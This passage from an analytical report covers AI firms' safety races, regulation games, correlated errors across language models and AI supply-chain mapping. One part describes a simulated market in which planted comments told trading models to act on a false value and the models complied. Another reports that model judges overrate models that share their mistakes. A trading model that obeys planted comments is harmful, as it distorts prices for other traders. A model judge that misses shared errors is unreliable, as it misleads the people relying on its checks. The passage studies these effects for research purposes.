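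The 100 firms in the model imitate each other rather than working out their best strategy. They meet in pairs, and a firm that sees another earning more will probably adopt its strategy. The available strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, meaning that the firm starts out safe and then repeats its rival's last move.

Consider a short race, in which the prize matters far more than the income along the way. The speed factor is 1.5 and the probability of disaster is 60%. If a safe firm with a safe rival earns 1 per round, the other earnings are:

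| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An unsafe firm with a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, and wins it 1.5 times as fast. That would earn it 3, but it keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, so it earns 1.2 on average, compared with 1 if both firms were safe. Cutting corners also earns more against an unsafe rival, so it spreads until every firm is unsafe and earns 0.6.

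In general, firms as a group earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% in this example. But copying favours whichever strategy earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe firm's earnings against the two add up to 1, and an unsafe firm's add up to 3*s*(1 − *p*), so safe play spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play takes over although all the firms would be better off with safe play. Near the top of this range, say at 70%, no firm in an all-safe population would gain by switching to unsafe play, as in the file-screening example. Unsafe play still takes over there because it earns more on average when a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

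The conditional strategy doesn't help in a short race, because a firm that waits for its rival to cut corners responds too late to win. The risk of detection doesn't help either, because an unsafe firm that loses a round's income can still win the prize. Han and colleagues got the same result when detection cost a firm several rounds' income. The problem gets worse with more competitors, since one unsafe firm can take the prize from any number of safe ones. With five firms, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%.

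Han and colleagues would let firms take risks when the chance of disaster is below 33%, which they call the innovation zone, because firms as a group then earn more by cutting corners. In the main version of their model, a disaster hurts only the firm that caused it, and in a variant it also hurts that firm's rivals. Neither version counts the harm to customers or the public, who might not accept a 30% chance of disaster so that a firm can win a prize sooner.

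Safe play does much better in a long race, where the income in each round matters more than a distant prize. With the paper's values for income and safety costs (4 and 1 per round), the conditional strategy has the advantage over unsafe play once the probability of disaster exceeds 25%. If unsafe firms also face a 50% chance of detection in each round, the threshold falls to 17%. Han and colleagues worry that firms may be too cautious in a long race, because without detection, firms as a group would earn more from unsafe play at any probability of disaster up to 50%.

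So it matters which kind of race AI firms are in. Sellers of support assistants earn money every month and several can survive, so their market probably looks more like the long race. A contest to be first with a much stronger general-purpose model may look more like the short one. Nobody has measured the probability of disaster in either. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledges that such data usually don't exist early in a technology's development. Han also describes later simulations of a policy to avoid overregulation. In these simulations, punishing every firm that took risks held back useful innovation. Letting firms choose whether to sign binding safety agreements, and punishing only those that broke them, gave good results without that drawback.

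The copying rule is a strong assumption because it requires firms to see which rivals cut corners and how much they earn. A real firm may see only that a rival launched early, and may wrongly conclude that the rival skipped its tests when it was just faster. Researchers can use laboratory races to test whether people under pressure copy each other in this way. Companies' published safety policies give rivals something more definite to copy.

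### Firms with many rivals

In the basic race model, any firm can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places firms on networks. Each firm races only its neighbours, adds up its earnings from those races, and occasionally copies a neighbour, usually one that earns more. For simplicity, each firm in the simulations is either always safe or always unsafe.

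On a grid of 1,024 firms with four neighbours each, the results were almost the same as without a network. They changed much more on uneven networks of 1,000 firms, which averaged four links per firm but had a few *hubs* with far more. In a short race on these networks, unsafe play was much rarer across most of the range where it would otherwise have taken over, and rarer still when a firm's neighbours were also linked to each other. Unevenness did little, however, when the probability of disaster was only slightly above the level at which safe play becomes better for the group.

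In a short race, highly connected firms slow the spread of safety shortcuts if disaster is fairly likely, because they switch to safe behaviour more readily than other firms and their neighbours follow. If disaster is unlikely, they lead the switch to unsafe behaviour instead. In a long race, highly connected firms favour risk-taking whether or not it is good for the group.

The earnings in the example above suggest why hubs can favour safety. A hub that cuts corners earns 1.2 from each safe neighbour at first, but only 0.6 from each once its success leads them to copy it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it keeps earning 1 from each.

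Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some firms permanently safe, starting with the best-connected firms, or hubs. In a short race with a substantial risk of disaster, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play among the other firms, and then converting less connected firms added little. In a long race, converting only the largest hub made the whole population safe in most runs, even where the group would have earned more by taking risks.

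These results depend on hubs earning more than other firms. A firm with a hundred rivals collects earnings from a hundred races, so its neighbours want to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of rivals, the uneven networks behaved much like the grid. A technology group that competes in a dozen markets may well earn more than a specialist in one, but a firm that has many rivals because anybody can make its product may not.

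The links in these networks also connect competitors rather than suppliers and customers. A cloud provider with thousands of customers is a hub of the supply chain, but it isn't racing those customers, and a shop that rents its servers has no reason to copy its strategy. The result applies more directly to a firm such as Intercom, which sells models to companies that may compete with it.

### A base-model maker and a specialist

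In the file-screening example, companies become more willing to protect themselves when their partners do. Kunreuther and Heal point out that vaccination has the opposite effect, because a person whose neighbours are all immune gains little from a vaccine. The same is true of any check for faults that come from someone else. If a base model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost a retailer 1,000, a test that reliably finds the flaw is worth 100 to the retailer. If the supplier has already tested the model and reduced the chance to 1%, the retailer's test is worth only 10, so it makes sense to skip the test if it costs 85. Skipping a test because the supplier has already done one is called *reliance*, and it is harmless as long as the supplier has in fact tested the model.

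Suppliers can rely on their customers too. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a firm that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The maker first sets the product's level of safety, which the specialist can then raise but not lower. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

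In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in. Let revenue be twice the final level of safety, *f*, and let the firms split it equally, so that each receives *f*. If the maker contributes *m*, the profits are

- maker: *f* − *m*²
- specialist: *f* − (*f* − *m*)².

We solve such a game backwards, starting with the specialist, which takes *m* as given. If it adds *x*, it earns *x* more and spends *x*², so its profit is highest at *x* = 0.5. The maker expects this, does the same calculation for its own contribution, and also chooses 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

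Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.9 and requires nothing of the maker. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule gives the maker a new option that lowers final safety from 1.0 to 0.9. If the maker contributes 0.5 as before, it still earns 0.75. If it contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.9 to stay in business. This costs the specialist 0.81 and leaves it a profit of 0.09, which is still better than giving up. The maker then receives 0.9 and spends nothing, so it prefers to contribute nothing.

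With these numbers, any floor on the specialist between 0.75 and 1.0 makes the product less safe. A floor below 0.75 has no effect, because the maker would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A floor above 1.0 improves safety, but the specialist bears the cost. At 1.2, the maker contributes only about 0.10, just enough to keep the specialist in the market, and the specialist makes no profit.

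A floor on the maker as well prevents the fall in safety, if it is high enough. With 0.5 for the maker and 0.9 for the specialist, final safety is back at 1.0. With only 0.3 for the maker, it stays at 0.9, because the maker earns 0.81 by doing the minimum and letting the specialist do the rest. Higher floors on both firms can improve on having no rules:

| Floor on maker | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
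|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two firms earn more when a regulator forces them to spend more on safety. Without rules, each firm stops adding safety when its own half of the extra revenue no longer covers the cost, and ignores the half that goes to its partner. Both would gain by agreeing to add more, but the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking the agreement. Rules that bind both firms remove that temptation. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

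Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak safety floor on the specialist will reduce safety. The danger is greater when the maker has the larger share. In the example, if the maker takes 20% of the revenue, only floors above 0.9 reduce safety, but if it takes 80%, floors above about 0.61 do. They also used a computer to solve nearly 50,000 games in which firms invest in both performance and safety and bargain over the revenue, and found that floors can reduce safety there too.

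The theorem assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. If they didn't, the firms in the example would provide no safety without a rule, and even a weak floor would be an improvement. Customers can't see many of the faults that matter most in AI products before they buy.

The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the maker leaves out. Hopkins and colleagues showed that a downstream developer cannot undo some upstream choices, in which case a specialist might fail to meet the floor however much it spent. The model also includes only one maker. If there were others, a specialist whose profit had fallen from 0.75 to 0.09 would look for another supplier, so high *substitutability* might stop a maker from doing this, unless the specialist has built its product around that maker's AI model.

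### Whether shared parts make firms more careful

None of these models explicitly includes modules. Han and colleagues start all firms level in their race model, but in a real market one firm may be well ahead. If the model is changed to allow for such a lead, it can still show how shared parts might intensify rivalry.

In the same 100-round race, with a speed factor of 1.5, a firm with a 40-round lead needs 60 more rounds at a safe pace. Its rival, still at the start, needs 67 even if it skips every safety precaution, so the leader can be careful and still win. With a 20-round lead, the leader needs 80 rounds and the rival can overtake it. At this speed factor, a shortcut can't close a gap of more than a third of the race. If both firms rent the same base model, and it provides most of the capability that used to separate them, the gap may disappear and the shortcut may decide who wins.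 Intercom has similarly warned that firms with the same off-the-shelf model have no lasting advantage.

Rented components also make it cheaper to enter the race, and having more competitors makes unsafe play more tempting. If a component arrives already tested, a firm saves little time by skipping the remaining checks, but this helps only modestly. Safe play spreads once the probability of disaster reaches a certain threshold, and reducing the speed factor from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers that threshold from 78% to 70%. Even with a negligible speed advantage, the threshold would be 67%, because a firm that finishes one day early still takes the whole prize.

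This argument assumes that the prize is large. If every firm can rent the same model, winning may not be worth much, since others can soon offer a similar product. The market then looks more like the long race, in which safe play can compete with unsafe play even when disaster is much less likely. The large prize may instead go to whichever firm makes the model that everyone rents. Shared parts could therefore plausibly weaken competition among sellers of support assistants while intensifying it among developers of base models. The size of either effect can't be determined from these strategic models.

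The argument that shared parts make firms safer comes from interdependent security. Suppose 100 companies use one supplier. As in the file-screening example, each company has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 through its own carelessness and can remove that risk for 85. A careless supplier adds a 30% chance of the same loss for every customer, and the customers pose no danger to each other. While the supplier is careless, no customer finds it worthwhile to protect itself, and each has an expected cost of 370. If the supplier removes its risk to customers, they all protect themselves, and the cost to each falls to 85. The supplier's decision saves each customer 285, or 28,500 in total.

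Suppose the supplier's precaution costs 5,000. If each customer had its own supplier, nobody would pay 5,000 to save 285. When 100 customers share one supplier, the precaution costs each of them 50, well below the 285 that each saves. Modular design can therefore make safety work affordable, just as it makes the component itself affordable.

The supplier won't spend 5,000 on a precaution that prevents only 1,000 of its own losses unless its customers make up the difference. It could add the cost to its price if customers can tell a careful supplier from a careless one. If they can't, a competitor that skips the precaution and charges 50 less will take its business.

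A supplier that later drops the precaution can undo all of this at once. Customers that notice will find that their own protection is now worth 70 but costs 85, and may drop it too. Customers that had skipped a test because they trusted the supplier would face a larger expected loss. For the retailer in the earlier example, the expected loss from a flawed base model would rise from 10 to 100. That would be a good reason to start testing again, but the retailer would have to know that the supplier had dropped the precaution.

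## Experiments on shared models and on rivals under pressure

A count of suppliers doesn't show whether they fail independently. Researchers can learn more by asking many language models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Other experiments trace a design choice from a base model into the products built on it, or put people in charge of rival companies and record when they cut corners.

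### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice exam questions. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard had 71 models from 15 companies, each answering 14,042 questions with four options. The other leaderboard, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job adverts, and rated 450 of the CV and advert pairs by hand for comparison.

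Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Random picks would match a third of the time on Helm, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, against 13% for random picks, and every single pair was above the random level. In the CV test, the models' departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 a perfect one.)

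A company with a support assistant will usually care more about whether its assistant and a competitor's are wrong at the same time than about which wrong answer the competitor's gives. The averages for Helm allow a rough estimate of how often both are wrong. A typical model got about 29% of the questions wrong, so two unrelated models would both have been wrong on about 8%. The real pairs were both wrong on about 16%, and two firms using the same model would both have been wrong on 29%. Buying from a different company therefore reduced shared errors, but only by about 60% as much as buying an unrelated model would have.

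Shared origins explain part of the overlap. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture, or basic design, matched 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also matched more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average (roughly the top sixth) matched about 74% of the time instead of 60%, while coming from the same company added only 2 points.

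Some pairs of models made almost identical errors for no obvious reason. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the software company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and on those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Buying both would have given a customer practically no variety. Subscribers who don't know which open-weight model Fin's Apex came from can't rule out a similar overlap with another product they use.

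The newest of these models date from late 2024, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The data can't show whether the pattern has continued since then. If it has, a firm's assistant is now wrong less often, but when it is wrong, its competitors' assistants are more likely than before to be wrong in the same way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, on which popular leading models scored higher as their capability rose. The measure is based on how much two models agree beyond chance. If each answers 90% of questions correctly, chance alone will make them both right or both wrong on 82%. If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, and score 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement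 and accounts for each model's confidence.

### How much agreement is too much

Researchers call a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models a *monoculture*. Whether the leaderboards are evidence of one depends on how often unrelated models would agree, according to Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly self-criticism.)

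Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Every model then scores 70% overall. Two unrelated models will both be wrong on about 15% of the questions, rather than the 9% expected from their overall scores alone, because most of their mistakes fall in the hard half. This is close to the pattern on Helm, and it can arise without any connection between the models.

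Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If three-quarters of the models that miss a question pick the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two, two unrelated models that both miss it will give the same answer 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

To allow for such differences, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is as well as how able each candidate is. In their version, the chance of a correct response is

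Φ(*aθ* + *d*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as an item of its own, so the formula also allows for traps. They then subtracted the predicted results from the real ones and checked whether the remainders for different models still moved together. On Helm, most of the apparent connection vanished, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face it shrank, but part of it remained.

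The method can miss a flaw that all the models share, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. If every model tends to fail the same questions, the method rates those questions as hard and doesn't detect the shared flaw. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, although they probably have much of their design and training data in common. A connection appeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models. They found the same pattern in 57 much simpler models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The 40 that used one particular technique seemed unrelated until models that worked differently were added.

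They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Someone therefore has to decide, before looking at the data, which causes of agreement the baseline should account for. It seems reasonable to include the difficulty of the questions but not a shared manufacturer.

Jo and colleagues looked for signs of shared origins by allowing each model two kinds of ability instead of one. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters, which had little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects but matched the models' developers and families fairly well. So some of the agreement on that leaderboard is due to shared origins, despite the objection. The Helm results are inconclusive. Its models differ along a single scale from weak to strong, either because they have nothing else in common or because they are so alike that the data can't reveal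 what they share.

The link between accuracy and shared mistakes is also uncertain. Strong models miss only the hardest questions, and they may give the same wrong answer to these because one wrong option is especially tempting or the official answer is mistaken. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them.

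For a firm, the dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. Two models on Helm were both wrong on about 16% of the questions, whatever the reason. If the questions were simply hard, an entirely independent model would get them wrong too, and the firm needs staff who can take over. If the models learned the same errors from the same data, a supplier with different data could help.

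### Forecasts and trades

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models from different companies on a less tidy task. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already public, so Spiro could work out each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, or 0.77 on average. By the usual formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), averaging the three models is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro puts it at 1.3.)

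Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Forecasters' errors on a question are all measured against the same outcome, so a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and independently pick probabilities around 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If 40% of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.86. A high correlation can therefore arise without shared training, simply because none of the forecasters can predict the outcomes.

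The models may also have read some of the answers during training. When Spiro set aside the 27% of questions on which all three were both correct and extremely confident, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter misses any answer that only one or two of the models had seen, and it also removes questions that were just easy. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o and Gemini did hardly better than someone who says 50% every time, which makes them similar to the two imaginary forecasters. The three models did share one clear error, though, as they all overestimated the chance of a Yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

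Shared errors do more harm if people adopt them. Spiro studied 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth, and Spiro found no significant further influence from the models. The test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users as a group were far more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. A small retailer with no forecasting experience might well behave differently.

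In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading situations in an imaginary market. Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value, so they subtracted each model's usual response to that gap and compared what was left. The remainders matched more closely in pairs of more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

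If the remainders of *N* traders each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, *σ*² was 0.021 and *ρσ*² was 0.010. With eight models correlated to this degree, the total would be about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent.

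Ross and colleagues then simulated a market over 100 rounds, in which the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, replacing more of the random traders with copies of the model kept the price closer to the true value. In another version, every copy also read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When only copies of the model traded, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone.

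Agreement among traders helped while their information was good and did damage once it was false. The false comments were a common exposure rather than a cascade, because each copy would have read them even if all the others had ignored them. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of the damage came from following instructions rather than from poor judgement. Because each market contained copies of a single model, the simulation doesn't show how much using models from different suppliers would have helped.

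### Job applicants who face similar models

Kim and colleagues used their CV ratings to test whether similar models would shut the same people out of every job. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job advert. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get none. When 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad match for the job, and careful human recruiters working separately would have turned many of them down too.

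In a further simulation, each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem about firms that share a ranking. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more. The test of hiring quality covered only 30 applicants and 15 jobs and used the researchers' own ratings as the standard, so the order of the arrangements is more informative than the gaps between them.

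Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model. Every firm then had the same ranking, so the top applicants received offers from many firms and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending out more applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one. With random rankings, they were about seven times as likely, because each application gave them another independent chance.

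### Using one model to check another

Developers often have one language model mark another's work, since human markers are slow and expensive. The check is weaker if both models make the same mistakes. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. Judges also underrated more accurate models, since they couldn't recognise a correct answer to a question they had got wrong.

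Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the official solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. The largest Qwen model in the test, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

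Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

These results matter for firms that rely on each other's safety work. A supplier may truthfully report that a second model has checked the first. If both models have the same blind spot, a customer who skips its own tests because of that report is in effect relying on a single check. Kim and colleagues recommend using a set of known answers to correct the judge's scores, separately for each pair of models.

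### Whether flaws and safeguards pass downstream

Models from separate companies may or may not share a flaw, but a product trained from a base model starts with everything the base model has. Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens to a developer's design choices after that point, using the fairness requirements mentioned earlier as their example.

Hopkins and colleagues trained models to tell water birds from land birds in pictures. Most of the water birds in the collection appear against water, so a model can score well by looking at the background. The background stands in for a characteristic such as an applicant's sex. They trained base models with penalties of various strengths for letting the background affect the results. They then retrained the last layer of each model with a separate set of penalties, as a downstream firm might. In all they trained more than 10,000 models.

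The stricter the base model's penalty, the more accuracy the downstream developer had to give up to reach the same level of fairness. Each developer chose one of three definitions of fairness, and the base developer's choice affected this trade-off more than the downstream developer's did. It didn't reliably help when both chose the same definition.

Hopkins and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which further training undid a base model's fairness or brought back information its developer had trained it to forget. A supplier tests its model before the customer changes it, so a firm that adapts the model and relies on those tests may be depending on a property the product has lost.

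The bird experiment leaves most of the base model untouched, which makes the upstream developer's choices more likely to persist. A firm that retrains an entire language model might undo more of those choices, including safeguards. The experiment also started with a deliberately added safeguard rather than an unnoticed flaw, so it doesn't measure how often downstream products inherit flaws.

Information about a component can also deteriorate as it passes downstream. In Hopkins and colleagues' other case study, the maker of a hiring tool can estimate how each fact about an applicant affects its own model's score by changing the inputs slightly and watching the output. Testing every supplier's model this way could take hundreds or thousands of tries per model and would be expensive, so the maker multiplies its suppliers' estimates by its own.

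Suppose an extra year of experience raises a supplier's rating by 2 points, and each point raises the final score by 3. The true effect of the year is 6 points. If each firm overestimates its part by 10%, the combined estimate is 7.26, or 21% too high. Five such steps would make it 61% too high. Real errors will partly offset each other, but not enough to prevent the decline that Hopkins and colleagues saw in their simulations. The same arithmetic could apply to estimates of risk if each firm multiplied a supplier's figure by its own and nobody tested the finished product.

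### Rivals in a laboratory race

Safety shortcuts can also spread between rivals by imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with people recruited online who played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. The game resembles the race model by Han and colleagues, but uses human players instead of fixed strategies.

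In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player's company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100, and if the two were level, each won 50.

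A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. Its risk was the share of rounds it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which group the pair belonged to. For a race of nine rounds in which neither company ever changes its choice, the expected earnings are:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
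|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe development earns a company more whatever its rival does. At 60%, a company that can't change course does best by matching its rival, as with the two companies that screened files for each other. At 90%, two safe companies earn about eight times as much as two unsafe ones.

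Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions. They expected less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, and more from people who had favoured risk in a separate test. They added the 10% group later. But the 60% and 90% groups played unsafe about equally often, and attitudes to risk didn't predict what people did. Players often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group, where they could lose nearly everything by doing so.

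The better-known results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han devised afterwards, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's move in the previous round. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to play unsafe later.

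The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with more unsafe play by those in the lead.

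The rules could also explain some of the effect. Setbacks hit only companies that win or tie, so a player who was sure to lose could earn an extra 1.4 in every remaining round by playing unsafe, with no risk. Such a player could have played unsafe without any fear of falling behind or hope of catching up. In a real market, a company that comes second can still be sued, and its product can still hurt someone.

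Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results don't establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Someone who plays unsafe in the third round may be reacting to the opponent's unsafe move, but the opponent may have been reacting to that player's own unsafe start. An experimenter could separate these two effects by having some players face a computer that chose its moves at random.

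They also built a model in which players copy whoever earns more. It reproduced the general pattern of the results, but fitted best when earnings had only a weak influence on copying. At that setting, a player who earned 50 less than another would adopt the other's strategy 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the race model by Han and colleagues, successful shortcuts can spread through this kind of copying. The players in the experiment, however, seem to have responded more to their opponent's last move than to who earned more.

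### From participants to companies

Every participant in the race had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. People might have chosen the faster and better-paid option even without a rival or with a smaller prize. The groups differed only in the size of the possible setback, and whether it was 60% or 90% seemed to make no difference to how people played.

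After each round, participants also saw exactly what their opponent had done, information that real firms seldom have about their rivals. Secrecy could slow imitation by hiding safety shortcuts from rivals, or speed it up if firms assume that any rival moving fast is taking them.

The players were individuals, more than half of them from South Africa and Poland, making quick decisions for modest sums. In a company, managers, engineers and lawyers review a decision, and some of them are responsible for rejecting risky plans, which could make the company more cautious. Investors waiting for the launch may push it to move faster. Either influence could be stronger than anything an online game can reproduce. The game also let only the reckless company suffer a setback, whereas a faulty support assistant mostly harms its users.

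Tests of language models also leave out much of a company. An exam question goes to a model on its own, which has to answer, whereas a support assistant can look up the returns policy, refuse to answer or pass the customer to a person. Two firms whose models make identical mistakes may therefore fail very differently if one keeps experienced staff on the phones and the other has let them go.

None of the races involved a shared component. The argument that shared parts intensify rivalry depends on firms losing a lead that would have let them be careful. An experimenter could test this by giving one player a head start in some races but not in others. If the race model is right about shared parts, players should take more safety shortcuts when they start level. They might also stop competing if everyone can rent the same technology and the prize is small, so the experiment would have to vary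 the prize as well.

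## Field data on who supplies whom and what a shared vendor does

Real companies choose their own suppliers, whereas in an experiment researchers decide which models to compare and which players to pair. Companies also seldom publish a full list of their suppliers, so researchers have to work out who depends on whom from news stories, market estimates, regulators' surveys and, in one case, a supplier's own records.

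### A map made from news stories

Cen and colleagues mapped the AI supply chain using more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They began with 36 developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software searched Google for each developer's name along with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from the pages, including its type, who supplied whom and whether the deal was in force or only proposed.

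The raw records contained 15,406 names, partly because one company can appear under several. Cen and colleagues merged duplicates, such as Alphabet, DeepMind and Gemini into Google, and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. A relationship counts as one link for each month it is in the news, so the number of links isn't quite the number of deals. Microsoft and OpenAI alone account for at least 134 links, because an investment between them appears in the documents in all 48 months, a partnership in 47 and supply in 39.

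The language model seems to have read the documents accurately. Cen and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and confirmed 45 in full. One had the wrong status, and they couldn't check the other four, in some cases because a page had disappeared. The bigger problem is that the documents omit private contracts, and a company is more likely to announce a new partnership than the servers it has rented for years. About 80% of the links are each based on a single document.

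### The best-connected firms

Google has the most links to other organisations (1,345), ahead of Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Google also leads on *betweenness*, which measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI leads on *PageRank*, which gives more weight to links from well-connected organisations. Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream (1,817).

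Cen and colleagues used *SpringRank* to work out where each firm sits in the chain, which none of these measures shows. It gives each organisation a score so that, in most links, the supplier scores higher than the customer. When only supply links are counted, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC scores highest, followed by other suppliers of chips and computing. US government bodies, Uber and Salesforce, which now owns Fin, are near the bottom.

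The ranking by number of links is weaker evidence than it looks, because all fifteen of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 developers with which the search began. A search for news about those developers mostly finds deals that involve them, so they would look central even if other firms were more central in the real network. The number of links is also a poor measure of how much a firm matters to its customers. TSMC has far fewer links than Google, but it makes Nvidia's chips, and a long stoppage there could hold up most of the industry.

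### How concentrated the network is

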